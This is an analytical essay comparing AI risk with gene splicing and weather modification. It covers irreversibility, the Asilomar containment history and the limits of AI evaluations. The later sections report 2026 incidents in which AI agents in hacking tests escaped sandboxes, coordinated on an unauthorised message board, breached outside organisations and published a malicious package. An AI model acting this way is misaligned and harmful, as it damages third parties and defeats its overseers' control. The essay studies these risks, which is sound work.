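# Is AI risk comparable to the risks of gene splicing, weather modification and other technologies that might do irreversible harm?

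## What is being compared, and what "irreversible" means

In the 1970s, biologists warned that a mistake with gene splicing might be impossible to undo. Opponents of schemes to alter the weather and the climate have given the same warning, and since 2023 AI researchers and company heads have issued similar ones about advanced artificial intelligence. People debating AI often cite the older cases, sometimes as a model of caution and sometimes as proof that such alarms come to nothing. Both uses assume that the technologies are alike in the respect that matters. Checking that assumption requires knowing what each technology physically does and which of several meanings of "irreversible" applies.

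### The technologies

Gene splicing, or recombinant DNA, joins DNA from different organisms and puts the result into a living cell. It uses restriction enzymes and plasmids, both found in bacteria. The enzymes cut DNA into specific fragments, and many of them leave "sticky" ends that attach to each other. Plasmids are small rings of DNA that bacteria carry alongside their main DNA and pass to one another. A biologist cuts a plasmid open, cuts a gene out of another organism, lets the sticky ends join, and mixes the new ring with bacteria. Some of the bacteria absorb the ring and copy it whenever they divide. Stanley Cohen of Stanford described such work at a meeting in New Hampshire in 1973. Time's *Doomsday*, a magazine report on the dispute that followed, quotes Maxine Singer, who co-chaired the meeting, recalling that someone was "talking about putting any two kinds of DNA together." The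 technique led to bacteria that make human insulin, genetically modified crops, gene editing (which changes DNA in place) and the gene drive, an engineered genetic element that spreads through a wild population because more than half of an organism's offspring inherit it.

The main form of weather modification is cloud seeding, in which an aircraft or a burner on the ground releases fine particles, usually silver iodide, into a cloud whose droplets are below freezing point but still liquid. The droplets need a surface to freeze on, and silver iodide crystals resemble ice closely enough to provide one. The ice then grows until it falls as snow or rain. Seeding requires a suitable cloud, and its effect is local and short-lived. Solar geoengineering is often called weather modification too, but it is a separate proposal to reflect sunlight away from the whole planet, chiefly by putting particles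 into the stratosphere, where no rain washes them out and they stay for a year or two. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo had this effect naturally and cooled the Earth's surface by roughly half a degree Celsius. Nobody has yet tried solar geoengineering on a scale that would change the climate. Anyone who did would have to keep replacing the particles, and stopping suddenly would cause rapid warming, known as "termination shock".

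Advanced AI means systems at least as capable as today's best, including future ones that match or exceed people at most intellectual work. Developers train these systems rather than writing their behaviour line by line. They start with a very large set of adjustable numbers, run enormous quantities of text and other data through it, and use an algorithm to adjust the numbers until the outputs improve. The finished numbers are called the model weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers guard their weights, while others release "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone can download. A model that only answers questions does harm through the people who read the answers. An AI agent, which carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser or a computer terminal, can act on other machines directly. AI is hard to compare with the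 other technologies because it is a manufactured product, like silver iodide, but is also easy to copy, like a bacterium, and may pursue goals, which nothing else on the list does.

### Where the argument comes from

The best-known version of the argument from irreversibility comes from a 1976 letter to the journal Science by Erwin Chargaff, a Columbia University biochemist whose measurements of DNA had helped others work out its structure. Chargaff opposed the new gene-splicing experiments. He granted that people could stop splitting the atom, visiting the moon or using aerosols. "But you cannot recall a new form of life," he wrote, in a line still quoted on the website QuoteProject. Time reported that he also asked whether anyone had the right to counteract "irreversibly" what evolution had built up over millions of years, to satisfy the ambition and curiosity of a few scientists.

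That August, Liebe Cavalieri, a molecular biologist at the Sloan-Kettering Institute for Cancer Research in New York, gave the general public a longer version in the New York Times Magazine. *New Strains of Life—or Death* (Cavalieri, 1976) argued that people could, at least in theory, limit the danger from atom bombs, nerve gas or ozone-destroying sprays. Cavalieri wrote that DDT ceases to be a problem once factories stop making it, and that air and water gradually recover when the dumping ends. He considered spliced DNA different because the host cell reproduces it. He imagined a technician pouring weakened *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, down a sink. The bacteria carry genes from a cancer virus and pass them to ordinary *E. coli* in the drain. Sewage carries the bacteria to a shellfish bed, and people eat the shellfish. The bacteria settle in their intestines, spread from person to person,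 and eventually pass the cancer genes to human cells. In his view, a single unnoticed accident could contaminate the whole earth. Cavalieri also quoted Robert Sinsheimer, head of biology at the California Institute of Technology, who expected the new structures to escape and said "there is no way to recapture them."

Defenders of the research doubted that a dangerous microbe would ever spread around the world, though they did not claim that anyone could call it back if it did. Time quoted Bernard Davis of Harvard Medical School, who offered to drink recombinant DNA and stressed how hard it is for a microbe to become a cause of disease. It also quoted the chemist John Abelson, who pointed to five years of work without one reported infection and argued that, on the evidence so far, host bacteria tend to reject the unwanted genes or die. So the two sides were partly arguing about different claims.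 The claim that a microbe would spread needs separate evidence from the claim that nobody could get it back if it did, and the first can be false while the second is true. Claims that AI would cause harm and that the harm would be irreversible need separate evidence too.

Chargaff's line also mistakenly compares stopping an activity (splitting atoms, flying to the moon) with recalling a product (the organism). Biologists can stop splicing genes just as physicists can stop splitting atoms, and split atoms leave waste that stays radioactive for thousands of years. The fair comparison is between what remains after each activity ends. New organisms still look worrying on that test, because a population can keep growing after the laboratory closes. But other harms persist too, and Cavalieri was too hopeful about the air. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein pointed out that some greenhouse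 gases stay in it for centuries, which makes climate change irreversible "at least for all practical purposes" (Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*).

The comparison with AI became common in 2023. That March, an open letter called for a pause in the largest AI experiments, and hundreds of business leaders and academics later signed a short statement from the Center for AI Safety on the most severe risks. *DNA scientists once halted their own apocalyptic research* (Rogers, 2023), in the Los Angeles Times, compares the March letter with one from 1974 in which biologists asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments. Michael Rogers, who had reported from the Asilomar conference where the biologists drafted their safety rules, found the history fairly reassuring. There had been no genetic engineering disaster in fifty years, and genetics had turned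 out to be far more complicated than anyone expected. If AI did too, he argued, people would have time to think. He also held that an AI would need consciousness before it could set aside its makers' wishes and threaten human survival, a claim that has aged badly.

In September 2026 the Korean physicist Oh Se-jung (2026) wrote in the Korea JoongAng Daily that the debate felt different because advanced models had already behaved outside human control, which could be established without settling whether they were conscious. Oh was responding to a call to slow frontier development from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. He considered nuclear weapons and Asilomar as precedents but found only limited guidance in them, partly because gene splicing had little commercial value in the 1970s, while enormous sums now depend on AI. Oh was writing about control rather than reversal, but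 the demand he reports for regulation "before it is too late" implies a kind of irreversibility, a point after which rules no longer help.

### Action, effect and loss

An action, its effect and the resulting loss can each be irreversible, and people arguing about technology often switch between these meanings without saying so. A government can stop a cloud-seeding programme in an afternoon, and the seeded clouds will be gone by the next day, but if the programme caused a flood, any deaths would be permanent. An engineered yeast might persist in the wild for ever without hurting anyone, which would be a permanent effect with no loss. With AI, stopping the action can easily leave the effect and the loss in place. A company can switch off its own copy of a model while a stolen copy keeps running elsewhere, and medical records that the thief used it to steal and publish will stay public even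 if both copies are shut down.

This kind of analysis, taken far enough, makes the word "irreversible" useless. Time runs one way, so every loss is irreversible in some sense, even an afternoon spent on tennis instead of work. Sunstein concludes that whether an act is irreversible depends on how one describes it. If a state builds a highway in May, the decision is irreversible under a narrow description, because the land can never be used for something else that May, but reversible under a broader one, because a later government can tear up the road. Anyone who calls a harm irreversible therefore has to specify which earlier condition people would want back.

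Even in a clear description, "irreversible" can have several senses. Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses, and considers what each applies to and whether it only describes or also evaluates. To a physicist, stirring milk into coffee is irreversible, but this doesn't imply that anything bad has happened. A physician who calls nerve damage irreversible means that neither the body nor any treatment will restore the nerve, and implies that this is bad. An economist calls an investment irreversible when no later sale will recover the money, as with spending on an advertising campaign. The warnings of 1976 and those about AI are closest to the medical sense, applied to a species or a whole planet instead of a patient.

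A harm is irreversible, for practical purposes, if nobody can undo it at an acceptable cost within the time that matters to those affected. A recoverable harm either fades by itself or can be repaired, even if the repair is slow and expensive.

### Three grades, and what moves a harm between them

Some harms fade by themselves. If a haze of particles in the stratosphere dims the sun too much, it thins out within a year or two. Other harms last until someone pays to repair them. Foresters can replant a forest that has been cut down, and a hospital can rebuild its computer network from backups after a cyberattack. Still other harms, such as a death or the extinction of a species, can't be repaired.

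Which of these grades a harm belongs to depends partly on how much money is available for repair. Dredging can remove mercury-laden mud from the bottom of a lake, so the pollution is physically repairable, but if the work costs more than anyone will pay, the harm is irreversible for the people who fish there. Repair can also require more than undoing the original cause, which ecologists call hysteresis. A clear lake that turns murky when fertiliser runs into it may stay murky after the inflow drops back to its old level, and clear only after the inflow is cut much further.

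Time matters at least as much. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 91 scientific articles that made substantial use of these terms. It found no explicit definition in 74.7 percent of them, and two uses of the terms where the meaning could be determined. In the categorical use, no return is possible at all, as with extinction. The other use is relative to a time scale, so a change may be irreversible for people now alive but reversible over ten thousand years.

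How much turns on the relative use is visible in two definitions that Buhr and colleagues quote from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. Let $T_r$ be the time a system needs to recover by natural processes, $T_d$ the time it took to reach the disturbed state, and $T_i$ the time scale of interest. In its fifth assessment the panel counted a disturbed state as irreversible if

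$$T_r \gg T_d,$$

and in its sixth if

$$T_r \gg T_i.$$

A volcanic haze that forms in a day and clears in two years is irreversible under a literal reading of the older test, because recovery takes about seven hundred times as long as the disturbance. Under the newer test, it is reversible for anyone whose time scale is a century, but irreversible for a farmer who cannot survive one failed harvest.

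Both definitions leave out deliberate repair. If we include it, a harm is recoverable if it fades before a deadline $T$, or if someone can repair it before $T$ within a budget $C$. Somebody has to choose $T$ and $C$. Buhr and colleagues report that two influential studies of climate tipping points contrast a "political" horizon of less than a century with an "ethical" one of 1,000 or 10,000 years. A longer horizon does not make every harm recoverable, because melted ice may return over geological time but the species that died out in the meantime will not. Whether a harm is "too costly to reverse" is also partly a decision, and the people who make it are often not the ones who suffer the harm. AI can make the deadline very short. A hospital that restores its network in a week has suffered a recoverable harm, unless a patient in intensive care needed the network within hours.

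### Why irreversibility counts, and when it does not

A harm can be permanent without being important. Sunstein observes that losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible but calls for no special precautions. In his view, irreversibility at least makes a serious harm worse, but it doesn't make a trivial harm serious. Some international agreements are worded more loosely. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against "serious or irreversible damage". Taken literally, the "or" includes permanent changes of no consequence. American judges are stricter. They require a likelihood of irreparable harm before they issue a preliminary injunction, and on Sunstein's account the harm must also be serious.

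It is harder to say what irreversibility adds to a harm beyond its size. Sunstein distinguishes two conceptions that people tend to confuse. The economists' conception is option value, the idea that it is worth paying something to keep a choice open when nobody yet knows how bad a loss would be and knowledge will improve. The other, from environmental ethics, is incommensurability, by which Sunstein means that some things differ in kind from money, not that they are infinitely valuable. A person who mourns the extinction of tigers does not see it as the loss of a large sum of money that an equal sum could replace. Option value is a reason for a government to spend more on precaution, whereas incommensurability only rules out the reply that compensation will make up for the loss.

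Both ideas apply beyond the environment. *Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2010) extended them to public health and medicine, and nothing in them prevents their use for AI. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) adds a case that seems to fit AI rather well, in which people attempt a repair but outsiders can never know whether it was enough. The owner of a network that an intruder has controlled for months may be in that position even after every visible trace of the intruder is gone.

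### Catastrophic and existential harm

The size of a harm doesn't determine whether it is irreversible. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, therefore proposed one precautionary principle for irreversible harms, about keeping options open, and another for catastrophic harms, about guarding against the worst case. The Black Death was a catastrophe, meaning a harm on a huge scale that left survivors who could rebuild. It killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's people in a few years. Those deaths were irreversible, but the population grew back over the following centuries.

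An existential harm is human extinction, or a permanent collapse or subjugation from which humanity never regains its potential. Extinction is irreversible however much time or money is available, because nobody would be left to make the repairs.

People comparing AI with gene splicing can easily miss this distinction. The epidemic that Cavalieri thought might attack millions would have been a catastrophe in this sense, while much of the recent alarm about AI concerns extinction. A good record of avoiding catastrophes is therefore weak evidence about the risk of extinction, though a technology may have to go through many smaller failures before it could cause either.

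### Six questions for any technology

"Is it irreversible?" is too coarse a question to settle by looking at evidence. Six narrower ones are more manageable.

1. Does the harm show itself at small scale? If it does, people can test in a laboratory or on a single valley and stop early. If it appears only at full scale, the first real test is also the accident.
2. Does the source of the harm copy itself? A spilled chemical spreads thinner as it travels. A spilled organism may become more numerous, and so may a computer program.
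3. Does the harm fade when the activity stops? This is where silver iodide, carbon dioxide and a wild population of engineered insects differ most plainly.
4. Does stopping do damage of its own? People may come to depend on a technology so heavily that the off switch still works and nobody dares to use it.
5. Can anyone withdraw the knowledge and the copies? A regulator can empty a warehouse. A published method, or a file on a hundred thousand hard drives, is another matter.
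6. Can the source of the harm resist repair? Silver iodide cannot. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, with no plan behind it. A sufficiently capable AI system might work out what its operators are about to do and act first.

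## How gene splicing was tested before release, and how AI is tested

Biologists first spliced genes in small flasks, so they could look for harm before any organism left the laboratory. They spent most of the 1970s arguing about how to do this, and they left a detailed record. AI developers also try to find dangerous behaviour while a model still runs only on computers they control. In 2026, AI agents in some of those tests broke into the systems of organisations that had no part in the testing. No comparable incident is on record for gene splicing.

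### The experiment Berg put off

In the late 1960s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, began to wonder whether a virus could carry a foreign gene into animal cells. He chose SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters and makes human cells in a dish look like tumour cells. His group planned to modify a virus that infects bacteria so that it carried bacterial genes for using the sugar galactose, then join its DNA to the DNA of SV40 (Fredrickson 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). Janet Mertz, a graduate student in the group, was curious about putting the joined DNA into bacteria, because it might also reproduce there. The obvious bacterium to use was *E. coli*, a gut bacterium that laboratories had used for decades.

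Mertz described the work at a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York State in June 1971. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object. Pollack told him that if he wanted to do this, he should use a virus that doesn't grow in bacteria that live in people. Berg consulted other colleagues, found that some of them were uneasy too, and decided that autumn to postpone putting the hybrid DNA into *E. coli*. No regulator had asked him to. When a co-worker on the project left for Michigan the next spring, the postponement became indefinite.

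Millions of people had already received SV40 by accident. Makers of polio vaccine grew the poliovirus in monkey kidney cells, and some batches also contained SV40. In January 1973 Berg helped gather about 100 scientists at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, to discuss tumour viruses. The information they had on the vaccine's recipients suggested no change in the rate or type of cancer. This was fairly reassuring about the virus, but it was weaker evidence about SV40 genes inside a gut bacterium, which could keep copying them for as long as it lived in the gut.

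A small test might also find no harm only because it ended too soon. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out in its newsletter (*Promise and Hazards of Recombinant DNA Research*, FAS Public Interest Report, 1976) that tumours may take decades to appear. Bacteria carrying tumour-virus genes could therefore harm people for many years before anyone recognised that there had been an accident.

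### The letter of July 1974

Berg's decision to give up his tumour-virus experiment did not bind other scientists. At a meeting in New Hampshire in June 1973, biologists learned how easily they could now splice DNA. (Time credited the news to Stanley Cohen, but according to Fredrickson, Cohen's collaborator Herbert Boyer gave the talk.) The participants asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy asked Berg to lead a committee. Berg and Cohen thought this was urgent. Other laboratories were writing to ask for plasmids, and Time reported that some of them planned the same kind of experiment Berg had given up.

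The committee's letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, appeared in *Science* on 26 July 1974, signed by Berg, Baltimore and nine others. One hazard it described was that spliced DNA might spread widely among people, bacteria, plants or animals, with unpredictable effects. Biologists multiplied the DNA by putting it into *E. coli*, and strains of *E. coli* live in the human intestine and exchange genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease.

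The committee asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would link DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria, which might make cancer more common. The committee did not ask scientists to defer splicing ordinary animal DNA into bacteria, but it asked them to consider such experiments carefully because many animal cells contain sequences that also occur in tumour viruses. It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States, to oversee experiments on the hazards. The signers conceded that their concern was based on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

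Scientists disliked the request but complied with it. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, recalled widespread consternation but wrote that everyone observed the moratorium. Both had helped to lead the effort, so they are not neutral, but later histories support their account. Roy Curtiss, a bacterial geneticist in Alabama, stopped experiments he had already begun and sent a 16-page memorandum to hundreds of colleagues arguing for tighter restrictions. Ephraim Anderson, a British authority on intestinal infections, wished the Academy had been less pompous. He was offended partly because the version of the letter in *Nature* was missing a word and seemed to ban his life's work.

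Researchers complied partly because the field was small and its leading members had signed the letter. Most laboratories depended on public grants and had good reason to fear losing public trust, and hardly anyone stood to lose money by waiting. The list of deferred experiments was also short, and the wait was short because the committee had called for an international meeting early in 1975.

### Asilomar, February 1975

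About 150 molecular biologists, some 60 of them from outside the United States, came to the second Asilomar conference to decide whether to end the pause and on what conditions.

Fredrickson describes a rather disorderly meeting. A working group on plasmids presented a long and strict classification of experiments. Anderson asked its members which of them had experience handling organisms that cause epidemics, and they sheepishly admitted they had too little. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA and a signer of the 1974 letter, called for an end to the moratorium without the proposed categories of restriction. Singer asked him what had changed in six months. An open letter from the activist group Science for the People argued that molecular biologists could not regulate this work wisely by themselves, but the conference never formally discussed the letter.

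On the third evening a panel of lawyers talked about negligence, strict liability and the possibility that the Secretary of Labor would write the rules. Fredrickson thought that this made the scientists more determined to reach an agreement. If he was right, they agreed partly because they feared outside control and partly because of the biology. The organisers stayed up that night drafting a statement. Next morning Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, proposed to the meeting that the pause end and work proceed with appropriate safeguards. Nearly everyone agreed. When Berg called a vote on the whole provisional statement just before lunch, four or five people opposed it, including Watson and Cohen. Cohen objected that he couldn't support wording he had not seen. The following day a new NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

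### Physical and biological containment

The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* set out four levels of physical containment, with stricter levels for higher estimated risks. At the lowest level, workers wore laboratory coats and did not eat or smoke at the bench. The next level banned the common practice of sucking liquids into a pipette by mouth. For moderate risks, laboratories had to keep their air pressure below that of the corridor, so that air leaked in rather than out. High risks required air locks, showers at the exit, and filters or incinerators for the exhaust air.

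Physical barriers fail when people are careless, so the organisers put more weight on biological containment, which Brenner had championed at the meeting. This meant using organisms too weak to survive an escape, so that containment would still work if someone dropped a flask. The organisers wanted bacteria that could not live outside the laboratory, and plasmids that could not move to other bacteria or grow in them.

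The best-known product was Curtiss's strain chi-1776, which he named for the bicentenary of American independence. It cannot make diaminopimelic acid, an ingredient of its cell wall that human tissues do not supply. Without this acid, the bacterium keeps growing until its wall bursts. Chi-1776 also needs a supply of one of DNA's building blocks. Bile salts, which are plentiful in the gut, kill it.

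NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976 under Fredrickson, by then its director. They combined four grades of physical containment with three of biological containment. The middle biological grade, which chi-1776 met, required that no more than one cell in 100 million be able to keep the spliced DNA going in tests that imitated an escape. The guidelines still banned some experiments, including any deliberate release of a spliced organism into the environment. They applied only to NIH-funded work, and companies could choose whether to follow them.

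A survival rate that low sounds like complete safety, but it has to be multiplied by the number of cells. If a culture has volume $V$ and contains $d$ cells per millilitre, and a fraction $s$ survives an escape, the number of survivors is

$$N = V \times d \times s.$$

A dense culture holds roughly a billion cells per millilitre. At the permitted rate, a spilled tube of 10 millilitres would leave about 100 survivors, and a spilled tank of 10 litres about 100,000. The Asilomar organisers also worried about scale. They wanted stricter containment for large operations and postponed any culture of more than 10 litres whose spliced DNA could make a harmful product. They also admitted how little anyone knew about the survival of laboratory bacteria outside the laboratory, and noted that molecular biologists did not usually study it.

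### Could laboratory *E. coli* cause an epidemic?

In June 1977 about fifty scientists, many of them specialists in infectious disease, met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to consider that question. The organism at issue was K-12, a strain that came from a hospital patient in the 1920s and had lived in laboratories ever since. To cause an epidemic, a gut bacterium has to survive the stomach, settle in the intestine, make its host ill and then reach another person. Each of these steps needs particular genes. The chance of an epidemic is therefore a product,

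$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3 \times p_4,$$

in which each factor is the chance of one step given that the earlier ones have happened. One very small factor is enough to make the whole product very small.

The evidence suggested that several of the factors were small. When researchers fed K-12 to volunteers, it did not establish itself in their intestines. Other researchers had tried to make K-12 dangerous. They used older breeding methods to give it genes known to help other strains cause disease, but did not produce a fully pathogenic strain. Sherwood Gorbach of Tufts University, who chaired the meeting, reported unanimous agreement that inserting foreign DNA could not turn K-12 into the cause of an epidemic.

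Some of this was available earlier. Anderson and a British colleague had presented evidence at Asilomar that K-12 rarely passes plasmids to other gut bacteria, and the plasmid working group had made calculations about this. According to Fredrickson, the debate moved too fast for anyone to reflect on them.

The Falmouth findings were strong evidence, but on a somewhat narrower question than the 1974 letter had raised. The letter had also raised the possibility that *E. coli* would pass its new genes to hardier bacteria, which even a weakened strain might do before it died. Stuart Levy of Tufts later found that weakened strains survived in the human gut at higher levels than people had predicted. In addition, a risk estimate made by multiplying small probabilities covers only the routes to harm that somebody has thought of.

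Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH, with Israel and Chan, ran a separate experiment in mice to address the question about tumour viruses. They chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice at tiny doses and leaves antibodies that a blood test can detect. If polyoma genes could not get out of a bacterium and infect a mouse, viruses that infect less readily presumably could not either.

Interpreting such a test requires knowing how infectious the viral DNA is without any bacterium. Israel, Chan and colleagues measured this in *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (1979). Injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient at starting an infection than whole virus particles, but the mean infective dose was still only 0.0001 to 0.001 micrograms. Animals that ate microgram quantities, at least a thousand times as much, did not become infected.

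In companion experiments published in *Science*, the group spliced the polyoma genome into a plasmid, put the plasmid into weakened *E. coli*, and gave the live bacteria to mice by mouth or injection. Bacteria carrying a single copy of the genome infected none of the mice. The researchers had to cut open the circle of viral DNA to fit it into the plasmid, and a single opened copy doesn't readily close again into a working virus. But a cell can recombine two copies laid end to end and release a complete circle. When the group injected purified DNA containing two copies joined this way, some mice became infected, though far less readily than with the virus itself.

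NIH found the results reassuring because the virus's genes were much less dangerous inside bacteria than the virus itself, which laboratories already handled. Critics, including Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon in Nature, objected that the experiment had shown that a new route of infection was possible. Both descriptions fit the data, but NIH had the better case about the practical risk, because the infections required an injection of purified DNA, and people are not exposed to gut bacteria that way.

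### Was the fear a mistake?

NIH then loosened the rules. It made a major revision in December 1978 and further changes every few months, and in September 1979 its advisory committee voted to exempt most work with the K-12 strain of E. coli. Berg and Singer reported that by 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated and some were part of the curriculum in good high schools. Biologists had done millions of these experiments without a documented hazard to public health.

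Gene-splicing experiments from the years of strict containment are weak evidence about its risks, since little could have escaped from them. Later experiments, done with ordinary precautions or none, are better evidence. The record doesn't include the experiments that the rules continued to discourage, such as moving genes for potent toxins into robust bacteria.

Research also removed some of the original reasons for worry. Robert Sinsheimer had thought that the genes of bacteria and higher organisms were kept apart in nature, and feared that mixing them would upset the relations between these organisms. According to Berg and Singer, this concern largely faded after research showed that genes do cross between species in nature.

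Berg's view of whether he had been right to raise the alarm shifted a little over the years. In a television interview in March 1977, at the height of the public quarrel, he said it had been right "in that time and place" but that he didn't know what he would do if he faced the choice again, according to the history of science magazine Distillations. He was more settled by 2007. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* quotes him as saying that year that he and his colleagues had overestimated the risks, that they had no data to go on, and that "it was sensible to choose the prudent approach". In 2015 he added that most of the committee had privately thought the risk was small or nil, but that nobody could say it was zero.

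The episode can be both a false alarm and a model of caution, though people cite it as one or the other. A decision can be right even if the estimate behind it is wrong, as when someone insures a house that never burns down. Fredrickson insisted that nobody should judge Asilomar by the later absence of disasters, because the participants could not have known about it. He was right about the decision, but the absence of disasters is still relevant to judging the estimate.

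Given what people knew in 1974, a seven-month pause on a short list of experiments was a small sacrifice. Some biologists quoted in the FAS Public Interest Report went further and wanted to spend years learning to use a bacterium that does not live in people. They saw no great hurry, since any successes would last for ever. This is harder to defend, because patients who die in the meantime do not benefit. The strict rules also look less justified after 1977. Good evidence about K-12 had come in by then, but most of the restrictions stayed in force for another year or more.

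The fear about K-12 was unusually easy to check because biologists could test the strain everyone was using, and that strain would be much the same a year later.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Waiting for evidence has its own drawback, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't know enough about its harms to say what to change. By the time the harms are clear, factories, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct.

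The biologists of the 1970s partly escaped this dilemma by doing their risk research while the field was still small, under initially strict rules that NIH could revise every few months. Berg and Singer recommended the same approach for other hazards, and complained that governments often regulate only after a dramatic accident or keep strict rules long after they know the risk is minimal.

The method works less well when the organism is meant to leave the laboratory. *Regulating Biotechnology Research* (1987), an American law article, pointed out that regulators have to decide before an outdoor trial whether the risk of a release is unreasonable, although they cannot fully assess that risk until the trial is over. A greenhouse can help, but it doesn't contain all the insects, soils and wild relatives that a plant will encounter outside.

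### Testing an AI model in a sandbox

A capability evaluation measures what an AI model can do, ideally before customers get it. To test hacking ability, testers build a sandbox, which is one or more computers, usually simulated in software, that have restricted network access or none. They give the model a task, such as breaking into a practice server and finding a hidden string of characters. The model writes a command, a program runs it in the sandbox and returns the result, and the model writes the next one. A scoring program checks whether the model found the string. The testers repeat this many times because the model may succeed on one attempt and fail on another. They then erase the simulated computers.

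A sandbox is a form of physical containment whose barriers are software settings. A tester can therefore build a thousand sandboxes in a morning, but one wrong setting copied to all of them can leave them all open.

AI has no good equivalent of chi-1776, the bacterium that Curtiss crippled. He could still use it to copy DNA, because copying DNA and surviving in the gut are separate abilities. Testers who want to know how well an AI agent can break into computers can't cripple it in the same way, because the dangerous ability is the one they need to measure. Developers do weaken models in a sense, by training them to refuse dangerous requests and adding filters that block some of their outputs, but testers who want to know the worst a model could do often remove those restraints first.

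AI researchers also have little theory to rely on. Physicists could calculate whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, but AI Impacts observed that AI researchers have no agreed method of calculating the risk of extinction. Like the biologists of 1974, they have to learn from experiments, and those experiments need good containment.

### The tests of 2026 that reached real systems

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents in a hacking evaluation run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, examined the agents' actions. The roughly 1,200 agents in the evaluation were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message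 board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the scoring program worked.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that the agents it had been testing were probably responsible, and moved to contain them. The detailed reports came out on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack.

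Anthropic's cases took longer to become public. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that three of the company's models had broken into three real organisations during evaluations with faulty settings. One of the models published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library from which programmers download code, and the package ran on 15 systems. The evaluations went back to April, and Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July.

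OpenAI agents also probed US government websites over the summer. The company disclosed this only in late September, according to the Associated Press in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026).

These delays use up part of the time available for repair, because nobody can start repairing damage they haven't noticed. If detection takes $t_d$ and repair takes $t_r$, a harm is recoverable by the deadline $T$ only if

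$$t_d + t_r \le T.$$

A gene-splicing accident in the 1970s could in principle have gone unnoticed for decades, until the tumours that people feared appeared, so a week or even four months looks short by comparison. But the attack on Hugging Face was over in about two days, and a week is a slow response to an attack that fast.

### Ordinary security failures?

A security engineer might see the events of 2026 as careless laboratory practice, like sucking bacteria up a pipette by mouth, and say the answer is to stop doing it. A test environment with a working route to the internet isn't really a sandbox, and the testers would have had trouble with any active program they put in it. Human security testers also sometimes attack the wrong company because someone gave them the wrong address. The remedies are old ones, such as blocking outgoing traffic by default, keeping credentials off test machines,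 and having someone watch the logs.

This argument has considerable merit. It fits the Anthropic cases especially well, since the evaluations had faulty settings. It also implies that the problem can be fixed, unlike the spread of a microbe through the world's sewers.

But the explanation covers only how the agents got out. The harm that follows depends on what they can do, and a program that can only sort spreadsheets would do none. In July hundreds of agents found one another and worked together on an intrusion without the knowledge of the people running the test. Settings will also go wrong again. The Asilomar organisers assumed that good laboratory procedure could reduce escapes but not eliminate them, so they wanted a second barrier inside the organism. AI laboratories have to rely more on the first barrier, while putting steadily more capable agents behind it.

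### What a small test can miss

A clean test is weaker evidence than it looks when the harmful behaviour is rare. If an agent does something dangerous with probability $p$ on each run, the chance of seeing nothing in $n$ independent runs is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

If $p$ is 5 percent, ten runs will all look clean about 60 percent of the time. More runs would solve that problem. But if the behaviour occurs once in 100,000 runs, a test of 1,000 runs will miss it 99 times out of 100, and customers who run the agent a million times will encounter it about ten times. The biologists had the same problem when they tested litres of culture, but they could at least measure how fast a strain died and extrapolate from that rate.

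Multiplying the results of a small test doesn't predict behavior that appears only in large groups. Repeated tests of a single agent would never have revealed the message board that appeared in OpenAI's evaluation, because a single agent has no other agents to write to. OpenAI discovered it by running about 1,200 agents, and by then the test was large enough to do damage outside it.

Scientists at the Falmouth meeting could settle most of the argument about K-12 because the bacterium stayed the same. An AI developer replaces its model every few months with a more capable one, so a finding that the old model could not break out of a sandbox is almost no evidence about the new one. Testers can give the old model an artificial opportunity, for example by leaving a fake password where it will find it, and see whether it takes advantage. They learn something about its inclinations this way, but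 much less about plans that only a more capable system could think of, and an irreversible loss of control would presumably require such a system.

Gene splicing never produced even a small version of the accident people feared, and experiments gave biologists reasons to think it wouldn't. Small versions of the accidents people fear from AI have already happened, and so far people have contained them. These are useful warnings for anyone who expects larger failures to resemble them, but they give less reason to be confident that a small failure will come before every large one.

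## Engineered genes and software that copy themselves

Under the NIH rules of 1976, a spilled tube of weakened bacteria could leave about 100 survivors. That many molecules of a poison would harm nobody, but the bacteria might start an epidemic, depending on how many successors each one leaves.

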